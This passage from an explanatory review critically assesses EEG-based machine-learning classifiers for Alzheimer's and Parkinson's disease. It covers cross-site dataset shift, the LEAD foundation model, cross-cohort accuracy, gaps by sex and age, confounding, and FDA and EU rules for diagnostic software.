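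A person's result also depends on who else was recorded. Someone with a theta power of 0.28 would score −0.01 at hospital A and be classified as healthy, but would score +0.07 at hospital B and be classified as ill.

Adversarial training has the same weakness. In this example, theta power alone identifies the hospital 77% of the time, so the penalty for revealing the site pushes the network to discard theta power, the best sign of disease. Huang and colleagues warn of this problem when site is correlated with disease stage, age or sex. *Boundary-aware Prototype-driven Adversarial Alignment for Cross-Corpus EEG Emotion Recognition* (2026) describes a related failure, in which matching two whole datasets misplaces cases near the border between groups and can make a classifier worse.

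A safer correction compares only the healthy people at each site. Healthy people average 0.20 at both hospitals, so there is nothing to correct. If A's amplifier had added 0.05 to every reading, the healthy average there would have been 0.05 higher. This method works only if the new clinic records people it knows to be healthy and the amplifier affects patients and healthy people equally.

### An accuracy of 98% after adaptation

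Of the 83 studies in Huang and colleagues' review, ten used EEG, and six of those ten concerned imagined movements or emotions, not dementia. Four of the ten tested across datasets. Only one of these four, *LEAD* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), reported keeping each person's segments together when splitting the data. The review lists leakage control as not reported for the other three, so readers cannot tell whether those studies split their data properly. One person did all the searching and selection for the review, which is a weakness.

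One of the three, a 2025 study by Nirmala Devi and Latha, used adversarial adaptation between two public datasets and, according to the review, reached over 98% accuracy on both. One dataset, AHEPA, was recorded at rest. The other was recorded during a smell task and has 35 people: 13 with Alzheimer's disease, seven with MCI and 15 healthy.

The review lists the task as distinguishing healthy people, people with Alzheimer's disease and people with frontotemporal dementia without using diagnoses from the target dataset. The smaller dataset has nobody with frontotemporal dementia, so a model could not have learned to recognise it from that data. Either the model learned from diagnoses of frontotemporal dementia in AHEPA, the dataset it was tested on, or the test across datasets covered fewer groups.

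The number of people also makes the figure doubtful. To exceed 98% on 35 people, a classifier must get everyone right, and on all 88 people at AHEPA it can make only one mistake. The strictest AHEPA studies averaged 70% on the three-group task. The 98% is more likely the share of segments classified correctly, and if segments from the same people were in both training and test data, it is weak evidence of accuracy on new patients. The review also cites an accuracy above 98% from Jain and Srivastava, but their study involved no adaptation.

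Adaptation has more support in brain imaging. Huang and colleagues report that in several MRI studies, adaptation raised accuracy at the target site by about 5–22% over models without it, although the studies differ too much in design to rank the methods.

### LEAD

LEAD is a foundation model, a large model that others can adapt to particular tasks. Wang and colleagues, a different group from the Wang and colleagues who compared feature-selection procedures on the AHEPA data, released the first version in February 2025. It used Alzheimer's datasets with 813 people. The current version uses nine such datasets with 2,238 people, including healthy participants and people with other conditions.

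Four of the nine Alzheimer's datasets were used for pretraining, along with nine datasets of healthy people and patients with conditions such as epilepsy, depression and Parkinson's disease. Together they contained about 1,186 hours of EEG from 4,646 people. Much of this data came from two of the 13 datasets, which limits its variety. One supplied 1,379 of the 1,798 people in the four Alzheimer's datasets, and an epilepsy collection supplied 39% of the total hours.

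Pretraining used no diagnoses. The computer made two altered copies of each segment, and the network learned to give the copies similar outputs and other segments different ones. It also learned to give similar outputs to segments from the same person and different outputs to segments from different people. Wang and colleagues combined the two goals as

pretraining loss = 0.25 × segment loss + 0.75 × person loss

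So most of the pretraining taught the network to tell people apart, the same ability that produced the false 99.8% in Santa Monica. This does not cause a leak here, because nobody from the pretraining data appears in the later tests. But differences in equipment are an easy way to tell apart people at different hospitals, and this loss does not penalize the network for using them.

LEAD deals with differences in equipment in three ways:

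- For pretraining, Wang and colleagues reduced every recording to the same 19 electrode positions, choosing the nearest ones where a cap had a different layout. The network also receives each electrode's three-dimensional coordinates, so it can process other layouts later.
- They converted recordings to 200, 100 and 50 samples a second where the original rate allowed, and gave the network the rate of each segment.
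- They rescaled each electrode's signal within each segment to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. This removes differences in units and amplification, and it needs no batch of recordings from the new clinic.

The earlier layers can handle different numbers of electrodes, but the final layer takes a fixed set of features from every electrode, so a classifier trained on 19 electrodes cannot process a 32-electrode recording unless the clinic discards the extra electrodes or someone trains a new final layer on data from diagnosed patients.

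Wang and colleagues tested LEAD on the five remaining Alzheimer's datasets. For four of them, they used 80% of the people for further training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and repeated this five times. The fifth, APAVA, had one fixed split. The table compares F1 scores for the full method, the same network without pretraining, and a version in which only the final layer was trained on the new dataset. The F1 score combines how much of a group the model finds with how often its answers for that group are right.

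| Dataset | People | Groups | No pretraining | Final layer only | Full LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHEPA | 88 | Healthy, Alzheimer's, FTD | 81.1% | 83.1% | 94.0% |
| CNBPM | 189 | Healthy, MCI, Alzheimer's | 60.4% | 55.0% | 65.7% |
| APAVA | 23 | Healthy, Alzheimer's | 36.7% | 73.3% | 100% |
| ADFSU | 92 | Healthy, Alzheimer's | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ADSZ | 48 | Healthy, Alzheimer's | 100% | 96.6% | 100% |

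These tests used people the model had not seen, but each dataset had also supplied other diagnosed people for training. LEAD may reduce the number of diagnosed local patients a clinic needs for training, but its main results do not show that it can work without any.

The scores of 100% are weak evidence. All the F1 scores published for APAVA are consistent with a test set of four people, two ill and two healthy. Classifying all four correctly is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 40%. Wang and colleagues themselves caution that the three perfect scores do not mean the problem is solved, because experts had selected clean recordings for these datasets.

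On the AHEPA data, LEAD classified 82 of the 88 people correctly in a separate test that held out one person at a time, including 19 of the 23 with frontotemporal dementia. This is far above what strict studies had achieved, but LEAD also used a second recording of each person, made with their eyes open under a flashing light. With the resting recordings alone, its accuracy in the five repeated tests was 60%, below the strict studies' average of 70%. It was also 60% with the flashing-light recordings alone, and 94% with both.

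Wang and colleagues hypothesize that training on two very different recordings of each person makes it harder for the network to rely on personal quirks. A gain of 34 points from about seven more hours of EEG needs independent replication. The replication should check that each participant has the same ID number in both sets of recordings, because a mismatch could put the same person in both training and test data. Nothing in the paper suggests such an error.

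On CNBPM, the largest of the five datasets and the only one that includes people with MCI, LEAD recognised 54% of the people with MCI and misclassified 40% of them as healthy. Pretraining raised the F1 score on CNBPM by five points but left the AUC at about 0.80. When only the final layer was trained on CNBPM, LEAD did worse than a network with no pretraining, so the patterns learned in pretraining were not enough on their own.

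### Parkinson's disease in five American cohorts

Rasmussen and colleagues tested their classifier on sites that had supplied no training data. They collected recordings of 285 people from New Mexico, Iowa, San Diego, Oregon and South Dakota, made with several EEG systems and 32 to 64 or more electrodes. Participants in New Mexico closed their eyes for part of the recording, while those at the other sites kept them open.

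The network processes one electrode at a time. The software turns each electrode's signal into an image of how the power at different frequencies changes over about four minutes, and the network uses this image to estimate the probability of Parkinson's disease. The software then averages the probabilities over all electrodes and time windows and applies a cut-off of 0.5. It leaves missing electrodes blank instead of estimating their signals from neighbouring electrodes.

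The researchers also looked for a small set of electrodes that would work at every site. Using only the training cohorts, they ranked each electrode by how well it alone separated patients from healthy people, then kept the best two, four or eight. They did not use the test cohort to choose electrodes, which avoids the feature-selection leak.

They trained on every combination of one to four of the five cohorts and tested on each cohort left out. With *n* training cohorts there are C(5, *n*) × (5 − *n*) tests, which gives 20, 30, 20 and 5 tests for *n* = 1 to 4, or 75 in total.

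Before looking for disease, Rasmussen and colleagues tested whether a network could tell which cohort a recording came from. In most rounds it was right over 90% of the time on people it had not seen in training, even though every signal had the same sampling rate, average and spread. The processing may have provided one clue, because the software filled recordings shorter than 256 seconds with zeros. The median Iowa recording lasted 149 seconds, whereas every Oregon recording needed no filling. Two-thirds of the Iowa participants had Parkinson's disease, compared with about half in New Mexico and San Diego, so recognising the cohort would also help a network predict the diagnosis.

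The paper's headline accuracy of up to 94.1% was for the held-out South Dakota cohort of 17 people, 13 of whom had Parkinson's disease. Labelling everyone in that cohort as having Parkinson's would have been 76% accurate. The 94.1% is an average across classifiers trained on different sets of three cohorts, using eight electrodes. When the researchers trained on all four other cohorts, accuracy in South Dakota fell to 82%.

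Testing on one cohort after training on all the others gives the best guide to the performance a new clinic could expect. The counts below are calculated from the published accuracy, recall and precision of the version that used every electrode.

| Cohort left out | Accuracy from always giving the commoner diagnosis | Accuracy of the network | Patients found | Healthy people cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
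| New Mexico | 52% | 57% | 16 of 27 | 16 of 29 |
| Iowa | 66% | 77% | 77 of 81 | 17 of 41 |
| San Diego | 52% | 65% | 5 of 15 | 15 of 16 |
| Oregon | 64% | 73% | 26 of 38 | 17 of 21 |
| South Dakota | 76% | 82% | 10 of 13 | 4 of 4 |

The network classified 203 of the 285 people correctly, or 71%, compared with 62% for always choosing the more common diagnosis in each cohort. As in the five-country study, the main type of error differed between sites. The network missed two-thirds of the patients in San Diego and wrongly flagged more than half of the healthy people in Iowa. Using only selected electrodes did not solve this. With the best four, the network classified 199 people correctly, and with the best two, it flagged 121 of the 122 people in Iowa.

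Rasmussen and colleagues conclude that accuracy improves as the training data become more diverse. Averaged over the five target cohorts, accuracy was 68% with one training cohort, 72% with two, 73% with three and 71% with four. A second cohort helped, but the evidence for further gains is weak, and the four-cohort figure rests on only one test per target cohort. Adding cohorts also added people, so any gain could come from greater diversity, a larger training set or both.

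The researchers also argue that a model may transfer better from one cohort to another than in reverse. Their results for every pair of cohorts, again with all electrodes, follow.

| Training data include | New Mexico | Iowa | San Diego | Oregon | South Dakota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | – | 72.7% | 63.2% | 70.9% | 87.7% |
| Iowa | 65.8% | – | 65.6% | 69.4% | 88.2% |
| San Diego | 60.6% | 72.9% | – | 67.5% | 83.8% |
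| Oregon | 63.7% | 72.7% | 59.9% | – | 84.8% |
| South Dakota | 60.6% | 73.5% | 63.7% | 68.2% | – |

The averages match results from training sets that include the named cohort, alone or with others, although Rasmussen and colleagues present them as results of training on one cohort and testing on another. The table therefore makes differences between individual sources harder to see.

Accuracy was 87.7% when a model was trained on New Mexico and tested on South Dakota, but 60.6% in the other direction. Much of this gap arises because South Dakota has the highest share of patients, so a model that tends to predict Parkinson's will look accurate there. Accuracy depended far more on the cohort tested than on the cohorts used for training, and it was highest where one diagnosis was most common. Training sets that included San Diego gave the lowest accuracy in both Oregon and South Dakota, although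 Rasmussen and colleagues describe San Diego as a source that generalises well. Comparing AUCs would remove the effect of the different shares of patients.

Even the 71% may partly reflect the effects of medication. Where the data included medication status, the main analysis used only patients who were taking their Parkinson's drugs. This made the patients more alike, but the drugs remained a difference between them and the healthy people. The network could have learned an effect of the drugs on the EEG, which would carry over from Iowa to Oregon as well as a sign of the disease would. The patients had also been ill for an average of 4.5 to 7.8 years, depending on the cohort. Rasmussen and colleagues state that their models should not be used to make a first diagnosis, and that they did not test whether the models can distinguish Parkinson's disease from conditions that resemble it.

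## Differences by sex and age

A classifier can perform poorly for one group of patients while its overall accuracy looks acceptable. Suppose it is right for 90% of men and 60% of women, and researchers test it on 150 men and 50 women. It classifies 135 men and 30 women correctly, an overall accuracy of 82.5%. That is about one error in every six patients, but the error rate for women is two in five. To find such a gap, researchers have to report results for each group separately, which is called subgroup analysis.

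### Parkinson's disease in men and women

Kurbatskaya, Jaramillo-Jimenez and colleagues (2023) believed that *Assessing gender fairness in EEG-based machine learning detection of Parkinson's disease* was the first study of this kind for resting EEG. It combined recordings of 84 people with Parkinson's disease and 85 without it (89 men and 80 women in total) from Colombia, Finland and two American cities. Patients and controls were similar in age at every centre. Except at Turku in Finland, they were also similar in education, cognitive performance and the proportions of men and women.

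For each of 29 electrodes, the software computed relative power in six frequency bands and the ratio of alpha to theta power, giving 203 features per person. It then used the ComBat harmonisation method to reduce differences between centres. The classifier was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and turns the sum into a probability. Kurbatskaya and colleagues trained it on 118 people and tested it on the other 51.

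| Centre | Patients / controls in the study | Accuracy for men (number tested) | Accuracy for women (number tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa City | 14 / 14 | 80.6% (5) | 33.3% (3) |
| Medellín | 36 / 36 | 70.9% (17) | 60.8% (5) |
| San Diego | 15 / 16 | 83.3% (6) | 66.7% (3) |
| Turku | 19 / 19 | 100% (4) | 74.5% (8) |
| All | 84 / 85 | 80.5% (32) | 63.7% (19) |

The overall accuracy of 73.2% does not describe the classifier's performance well for either sex. The types of error also differed, as the classifier tended to label women as healthy. It detected Parkinson's disease in 88.4% of the men who had it but only 46.1% of the women. Among people without the disease, it correctly classified 74.3% of the men and 88.0% of the women.

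Reporting accuracy separately for each sex would not always reveal this problem. More than half of the women in the test set had Parkinson's disease. In a group where only 10% had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give an accuracy of 84% for women and 76% for men. The classifier would look better for women even though it would still miss more than half of those with the disease.

A lower cut-off for women might help, but the published results don't show whether it would. The paper reports AUCs of 0.81 for men and 0.67 for women, but every AUC in its results matches the average of the corresponding sensitivity and specificity, which happens when a program calculates AUC from yes-or-no answers instead of scores. If women with the disease score higher than healthy women but both groups score too low, a lower cut-off would find more of the patients. If the two groups have much the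 same scores, no cut-off would separate them.

### Possible explanations

The centre totals imply that the training set had 61 women and 57 men, so a shortage of women did not cause the gap between the sexes. Medication is also an unlikely cause. The patients from Iowa City, Medellín and San Diego were on levodopa, a Parkinson's drug, but only six of the 19 in Turku were. Turku supplied eight of the 19 women in the test and four of the 32 men, so the drug could have affected the results for women and men differently. But the classifier did better for women in Turku than for women anywhere else, so this imbalance is more likely to have narrowed the gap than to have caused it.

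Kurbatskaya and colleagues checked whether the patients the classifier missed were at an early stage. The missed men had mild movement symptoms or had been ill for 50 to 100 months, and the classifier detected every man in the most severe groups. The missed women had mild or moderate symptoms, but some had been ill for more than 100 months. This comparison involves only about two missed men and six missed women, and the researchers present it as qualitative.

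They also trained separate models for men and women. These kept 188 and 181 of the 203 features, with 169 in common. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 168, so the overlap is not evidence that the same features matter for both sexes. The paper does not give the accuracy of the separate models, so it is unclear whether training by sex helps.

Finally, they compared men and women on the shared features from the front and parietal (upper back) regions of the head. Several differed at the usual 5% threshold, but none remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The paper still suggests that Parkinson's disease is harder to detect in women because of lower activity in these regions. However, at one electrode, women with the disease had a smaller share of theta power than men but a larger share of beta. Because the features are shares of a total, they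 cannot all be lower in women.

### How much of the gap could be chance

The test group included only 19 women, so the difference in accuracy between men and women could be noise. Kurbatskaya and colleagues call the difference significant but report no direct test of it. The 95% intervals for accuracy, 72.0% to 89.0% for men and 54.1% to 73.3% for women, overlap slightly and are also too narrow. They were calculated by repeatedly resampling the same test people within each combination of sex, diagnosis and centre. For the three women from San Diego, this produced an interval from 66.7% to 66.7%, although three people are too few to determine the accuracy exactly.

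The published rates imply the counts below. The percentages differ a little from the paper's, which are averages over 100 resamples. The intervals use Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small groups.

| Result | Men | 95% interval | Women | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients found | 12 of 14 (86%) | 60–96% | 5 of 11 (45%) | 21–72% |
| Controls cleared | 13 of 18 (72%) | 49–88% | 7 of 8 (88%) | 53–98% |
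| All correct | 25 of 32 (78%) | 61–89% | 12 of 19 (63%) | 41–81% |

It is reasonable to doubt that accuracy differs by sex, because the intervals overlap widely. The difference in the share of patients detected is harder to dismiss, but Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.08, and this is the largest of several differences that could have been chosen. Results were worse for women at all four centres, which is suggestive, but three of those centres tested five women or fewer.

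The same uncertainty undermines any claim that the classifier works for women. Its true sensitivity for them could be as low as 21%, and there is little reason in the data to expect the 86% seen in men. A hospital that dismissed the gap as noise would still have almost no evidence of how well the classifier works for women, who are half of its patients.

### Gaps in both directions

More recent studies have found differences by sex in other conditions, and the results are not always worse for women. *Machine Learning Fairness for Depression Detection using EEG Data* (2025) reports gender bias in three depression datasets. The corrective methods it tested reduced the bias to different degrees, depending on the measure of fairness. *Deep Learning Approaches for Sleep Apnea Classification from Polysomnographic EEG Signals* (2026) tested several models on children's overnight recordings, and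 all the successful ones performed better for girls. Accuracy also peaked at ages 8 and 10 and was noticeably lower from 2 to 6 and from 13 to 18, which the overall scores did not show.

*Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech* (2026) found the reverse of the EEG result. In the larger datasets, classifiers performed significantly better than chance for women but not for men, even though the researchers had balanced the data by sex and diagnosis. Speech is a different signal, so this does not refute the EEG finding, but it makes it hard to argue that Parkinson's disease is simply harder to detect in women.

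EEG might reduce a gap in accuracy between men and women that comes from other tests. Amato, Lassi and colleagues (2026), in *EEG recordings during visuo‐attentive task reduce sex bias in Alzheimer's disease diagnosis*, studied 119 people with subjective cognitive decline and 19 healthy controls, and trained separate models for men and women. Models using only age, education, cognitive scores and performance on an attention task had an AUC of 0.72 for men (0.75 in the abstract) and 0.63 for women. Adding the brain's responses during the task raised the AUC to 0.77 for men and 0.75 for women. The share of people with cognitive decline who were correctly identified rose from 49% to 69% among women and fell from 70% to 67% among men.

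The AUC for women rose from 0.63 to 0.75, but the sample included only eight healthy women. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.44 to 0.82 for the first value and 0.60 to 0.90 for the second. Amato and colleagues report p < 0.00001 for the original gap between the sexes, but that test appears to compare repeated runs of the models on the same people, which add no information about new patients.

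Large pretrained models like LEAD may have similar gaps because, according to *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026), their developers rely heavily on public clinical and research datasets. Three of the four datasets in the Parkinson's study were also public.

### Age as a shortcut

The Alzheimer's patients in the five-country study were older than the healthy controls, so its classifier may have relied partly on age. Gemein, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Brain age revisited*, trained a neural network to estimate age from normal hospital EEGs. Its estimates for new people with normal recordings were off by 6.6 years on average. A classifier could therefore partly separate older patients from younger controls without detecting disease.

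The Santa Monica data that Brookshire and colleagues used for their leakage experiment show how large this advantage could be. The Alzheimer's patients had a mean age of 73.9 years (standard deviation 6.8), compared with 63.9 (11.4) for the people with subjective complaints. Each group had 18 men and 31 women, so sex alone could not distinguish them. If ages roughly follow a bell curve, age alone would distinguish the groups with an AUC of about 0.77.

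A network has to estimate age from the EEG, which adds error. With the accuracy that Gemein and colleagues achieved on normal recordings, a network that only estimated age would still reach an AUC of about 0.71 in Santa Monica. The AUC could be nearer 0.6, because their network did much worse on abnormal recordings, with an average error of 12.85 years and estimates that averaged five years too low. The actual classifier did no better than chance on new people, so it evidently made little use of age. A better-trained network might have used age and so appeared to detect Alzheimer's disease.

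Training a model on age and sex alone shows how much they could contribute to a classifier's performance. Shen, Tong and colleagues (2026) did this for the AHEPA recordings in *Explainable machine learning for Alzheimer's disease characterization using small-sample EEG data*. The patients were slightly younger than the controls, and the model without EEG had an AUC of 0.58, compared with 0.912 for the one with EEG. They describe the 0.912 as exploratory and probably optimistic because they chose one of the settings using results from the same people, but age still cannot explain much of it.

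### Sex and education as shortcuts

Sex can also help predict the diagnosis when one group has a higher proportion of women. In the second Chilean cohort of Belloli and colleagues, 23 of the 38 Alzheimer's patients were women, but only five of the 30 healthy people were. Labelling every woman as ill and every man as healthy would be right for 48 of the 68 people, with an AUC of 0.72. The EEG classifier trained and tested on this cohort had an AUC of 0.76.

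The test at an unseen centre is evidence against the suspicion that the model relied on sex to identify Alzheimer's disease. In the other three cohorts, women made up about 62% of the healthy people and 66% of the patients, so a model trained on those cohorts could learn little association between being a woman and having the disease. It still reached an AUC of 0.82 in the second Chilean cohort.

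Education differed even more. In Colombia, people with mild cognitive impairment had 7.4 years of schooling on average and healthy people had 14.1. By the same bell-curve estimate, schooling alone would separate the groups with an AUC of about 0.83. The EEG classifier had an AUC of only 0.52, so it was not detecting education from the recordings. Schooling may still have affected the diagnoses, since, as Shen and colleagues point out, it influences scores on short cognitive tests. National background is harder to study because equipment and recruitment also differed between countries.

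### Matching, adjustment and age bands

The most direct remedy is to match patients with controls of the same age. At the New Mexico site used by Rasmussen and colleagues, the original researchers matched 27 people with Parkinson's disease to 27 controls by age and sex. Researchers can match on several characteristics at once by combining them into a single propensity score, as in *Comprehensive methodology for sample enrichment in EEG biomarker studies*.

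Matching discards people who have no counterpart, and those who remain may be unusual, such as patients who developed dementia early. Matching also does not make a classifier equally accurate for everyone. The Parkinson's study matched patients and controls by age at all four centres and by sex at three, but still found a gap in accuracy between men and women.

Researchers who cannot match can adjust the features instead. *Data-driven retrieval of population-level EEG features and their role in neurodegenerative diseases* fits a straight line between each feature and age, then keeps only what the line does not explain:

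adjusted feature = measured feature − (*a* + *b* × age)

The result depends on whose data are used to fit the line. Suppose theta's share of total power rises by 0.002 a year in everyone, and Alzheimer's disease adds another 0.030. With the ages in Santa Monica, patients would average 0.050 more than the comparison group, 0.020 of it due to age. A line fitted to healthy people removes the 0.020 and leaves the full disease effect of 0.030. A line fitted to both groups together is too steep, because the older people are also more often ill. It removes about 0.027 and leaves 0.023, so almost a quarter of the disease effect is lost.

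Adjusting for age is unreliable when few patients and controls are of similar age. *Electrodermal Activity as a Potential Diagnostic Biomarker for Alzheimer’s Disease*, a pilot study of skin conductance, compared 20 patients with 10 controls. Their ages overlapped only between 46 and 63, a range that included nine patients and three controls. Adjusting for age removed the significant differences between the groups. The skin measurements may have reflected only age, or the adjustment may have removed a real effect of the disease, and the 12 people in the overlapping age range are too few to tell which.

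Testing within an age band avoids assuming a linear relationship with age. *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* also examined a voice-based dementia classifier. The patients were on average 30 years older than the controls, and age alone gave an AUC of 0.905, compared with 0.895 for the classifier. Among people aged 60 to 80, where the average age gap was 2.5 years, the AUC fell to 0.598 for age alone and 0.809 for the classifier.

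The result of 0.809 suggests that the classifier detected something other than age, but that could have been where a recording was made. In the restricted age band, 48 of the 50 people with dementia came from Canada, and all 45 controls came from the United States. The two remaining American patients were too few to match with controls and test this.

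## EEG software cleared as an aid to diagnosis, and what goes wrong when it is used alone

Comparing each patient with healthy people of about the same age is one way to stop software from mistaking age for disease. EEG software from VoxNeuro, a company in Toronto, does this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the software on 12 June 2026, but not to diagnose dementia or any other disease. That August, Meglio (2026), in *FDA Clears VoxNeuro's EEG-Based Cognitive Assessment Software*, described it as an addition to standard cognitive assessment.

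### What VoxNeuro's software measures

The software analyses a resting EEG, but four of its five tasks measure event-related potentials (ERPs), the brain's responses to particular sounds, images or decisions. In the auditory oddball task, for example, a person hears a run of identical tones with an occasional different one. The response to a single tone is too small to see against the rest of the EEG, so the software averages the stretches of signal that follow the tones. Unrelated activity largely cancels out, leaving a few peaks. One of them, the P300, appears about 300 milliseconds after the unusual tone.

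The software measures the height and delay of each peak and compares them with those of healthy people aged 18–34, 35–54 or 55–70. The usual score is the number of standard deviations between the patient's value and the age group's average.

Suppose the P300 arrives after 360 milliseconds on average in healthy people aged 55 to 70, with a standard deviation of 30. A patient whose P300 takes 420 milliseconds scores +2, slower than about 98% of the group, but the score doesn't identify the cause of the delay. Alzforum's *FDA Has Cleared New Cognitive Screening Tests*, an article about an earlier ERP device, notes that the main peak becomes weaker and later both as Alzheimer's disease progresses and as healthy people age. A healthy 70-year-old could therefore seem slow when compared with a group that includes 55-year-olds.

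A long list of scores will also contain some abnormal ones by chance. If a report had 20 independent measures and 5% of healthy people fell outside the normal range on each, 64% of healthy people would have at least one abnormal result. Real EEG measures are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but a doctor who looked only for abnormal scores would still find them in many healthy patients.

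The summary on the FDA website (2026) describes tests on 544 healthy adults at several American and Canadian sites. VoxNeuro used them to check whether its method of standardising scores worked, whether data from different sites could be pooled, and whether the measurements were reliable. The summary reports no tests on patients, so it gives no sensitivity or specificity for dementia. Meglio adds that a 2023 Canadian review found no published evidence on the effectiveness of the company's earlier systems.

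Consistent with this evidence, the software is cleared only for prescription use by qualified healthcare professionals, and it does not provide a diagnosis or clinical interpretation.

The FDA clearance for VoxNeuro's software covers ages 18 to 70, which leaves out many of the people a memory clinic sees. For example, in the main study of BrainSee, an MRI-based tool for people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), 95 of the 198 patients were 75 or older. VoxNeuro is collecting data from people aged 71 to 85 and would need a separate FDA decision to include them. Until then, a doctor who runs the software on an 80-year-old has no reference group of the right age.

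### Clearance to record an EEG

VoxNeuro used the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The clearance covers only the uses stated in it. For a headset that records EEG, the company has to show that the device is safe and measures the signal properly, but not that the signal can distinguish a person with Alzheimer's disease from a healthy one.

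The FDA (2026) cleared the UB ERP System, a cap with seven EEG channels, on 30 June, after a study whose test of effectiveness was whether the cap could measure a P300 in 80% of participants. A cap could pass that test even if the P300 were the same in people with and without dementia. The official wording states that the system draws no diagnostic conclusion, and that an expert must interpret the EEG together with other clinical findings. This wording is easy to misread, though, because it also describes the cap as recording brain activity "to aid in diagnosis".

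The same limit applies to recording at home, which Örebro University anticipated for its classifiers. In 2023 the FDA cleared a headset from Cumulus Neuroscience for acquiring, displaying and storing EEG at home or in a clinic, on prescription, according to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM). Cumulus Neuroscience (2026) has since reported that people with mild Alzheimer's dementia managed to use its platform for a full year, which is useful evidence that patients can make the recordings. Anyone selling a dementia classifier for the headset would still need evidence that the classifier works and a clearance that covers diagnosis.

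Companies sometimes describe a broader purpose than the one the FDA has reviewed. The chief executive of Neuronetrix told Alzforum that the company's Cognision device could be used to estimate cognitive performance, but the FDA had found it equivalent to an existing device for measuring ERPs. BrainScope's EEG device is cleared to help evaluate brain injury, and the company is still validating a separate EEG marker of dementia risk.

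As of early December 2026, no EEG classifier appears to have FDA clearance to diagnose dementia. But the agency has accepted software that does more than take measurements, and the conditions it set are a good guide to what a dementia classifier would face.

### NEBA and BrainSee

A company whose device has no equivalent on the market can ask the FDA to create a new category through the De Novo route. The FDA then sets conditions, called special controls, which later devices in the category must also meet.

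In 2013, the FDA cleared NEBA, an EEG aid for diagnosing attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in people aged 6 to 17. NEBA uses the ratio of theta to beta power at one electrode on top of the head. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *NEBA SYSTEM*, requires safeguards against stand-alone use in the design itself, as well as a warning on the label. A clinician first examines the child and decides whether ADHD is the main diagnosis, then sends this decision to the company with the EEG. A high ratio supports the clinician's existing diagnosis of ADHD. A low ratio leads to a recommendation to test for other conditions. If the clinician has ruled out ADHD, the company issues no interpretation, so the EEG cannot change that decision.

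The main study included 275 children and adolescents who had come to 13 clinics with attention or behaviour problems. A panel of three specialists, who did not see the EEG results, made the reference diagnosis. The following table shows the combined results for both age groups.

| Reference diagnosis | Clinician alone: ADHD / uncertain / other condition | With NEBA: towards ADHD / towards another condition |
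|---|---|---|
| ADHD (130 people) | 116 / 11 / 3 | 106 / 24 |
| Other condition (145 people) | 93 / 25 / 27 | 9 / 136 |

The clinicians alone had diagnosed ADHD in 93 people who, according to the panel, did not have it. With NEBA, only nine people without ADHD had a result pointing to it. However, the EEG also cast doubt on 21 correct diagnoses. This trade-off seems reasonable, because those 21 people would have had further tests rather than a final verdict that they were well.

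The benefit may be overstated, because the panel did not see the parents' rating scales and may have recognised ADHD less often as a result. The study also provides little evidence of how the EEG would perform alone. NEBA's 88% overall agreement with the panel came from combining the EEG with a clinician's examination, so it does not measure the accuracy of the EEG alone.

BrainSee, which the FDA accepted in January 2024, predicts dementia rather than diagnosing it. It uses a brain MRI, age, sex and cognitive test scores to score people with a form of MCI that affects memory from 0 to 100. A score above 50 means the patient more closely resembles earlier patients who developed Alzheimer's dementia within five years than those who did not. In the study of 198 patients, it identified 86 of the 118 who went on to develop dementia and wrongly flagged three of the other 80.

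BrainSee's sensitivity was 72.9%, but the 95% confidence interval began at 64.9%, below the 70% the company was supposed to exceed. According to the decision summary in Innolitics' *BrainSee*, the FDA accepted this because patients with a false negative would probably still be followed up for their MCI. That argument holds only if BrainSee is used as an adjunct. If a clinic had discharged everyone with a low score, 32 of the 118 patients the test should have flagged would have lost their follow-up.

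| Product | Input | Output | Ages | People in the main study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxNeuro's software | EEG at rest and during tasks | Comparison with healthy people | 18–70 | 544 healthy adults |
| NEBA | EEG and a clinician's diagnosis | Support for ADHD, or advice to test further | 6–17 | 275 with attention or behaviour problems |
| BrainSee | MRI, age, sex and cognitive scores | Similarity to people who developed dementia | 55–95 | 198 with MCI |

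The FDA's conditions for BrainSee also address dataset shift. The test data must be independent of the training data and represent the patients doctors normally see. Ninety percent of the patients in the study were white and only seven were Black, so the company must run another study after launch that includes under-represented groups, people with less education or other illnesses, and community clinics. It must also record what happens to patients who receive a wrong result. These requirements are sensible, but patients in these groups will receive results before anyone knows how well BrainSee works for them.

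An EEG classifier could not simply join BrainSee's category, which FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database defines as software that combines several sources of clinical data to predict decline in people already diagnosed with MCI. The definition excludes stand-alone diagnosis. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) lists the October 2026 clearance of NEXT-Cue, another MRI-based tool that estimates progression from MCI to Alzheimer's disease within five years. NEBA's category is closer because it covers software that interprets an EEG, but devices in it must have built-in safeguards against use as a stand-alone diagnostic.

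### The European rules

No single agency clears medical devices in the European Union. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, software that supplies information for diagnostic decisions is at least class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. Its manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess devices. The manufacturer must also state the software's intended purpose, and a certificate for software that supports a doctor does not cover its use in place of one. Dozens of notified bodies issue certificates, so it is harder than in the United States to find out whether an EEG classifier for dementia is on the market.

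The EU's AI Act adds a second set of rules. It treats AI in devices that need this outside assessment as high-risk, which would include an EEG classifier for dementia. Two of the duties for such systems concern the failures described in earlier sections. The data must suit the geographical and clinical setting in which people will use the system, and the people overseeing it must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output.

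These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the AI Act to simplify its introduction. AI covered by the device rules must now comply by 2 August 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026). The amended Act also lets the Commission limit particular duties where device law already gives equal or better protection, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Until then, a European clinic that buys an EEG classifier will depend mainly on device law for protection against poor training data and over-reliance.

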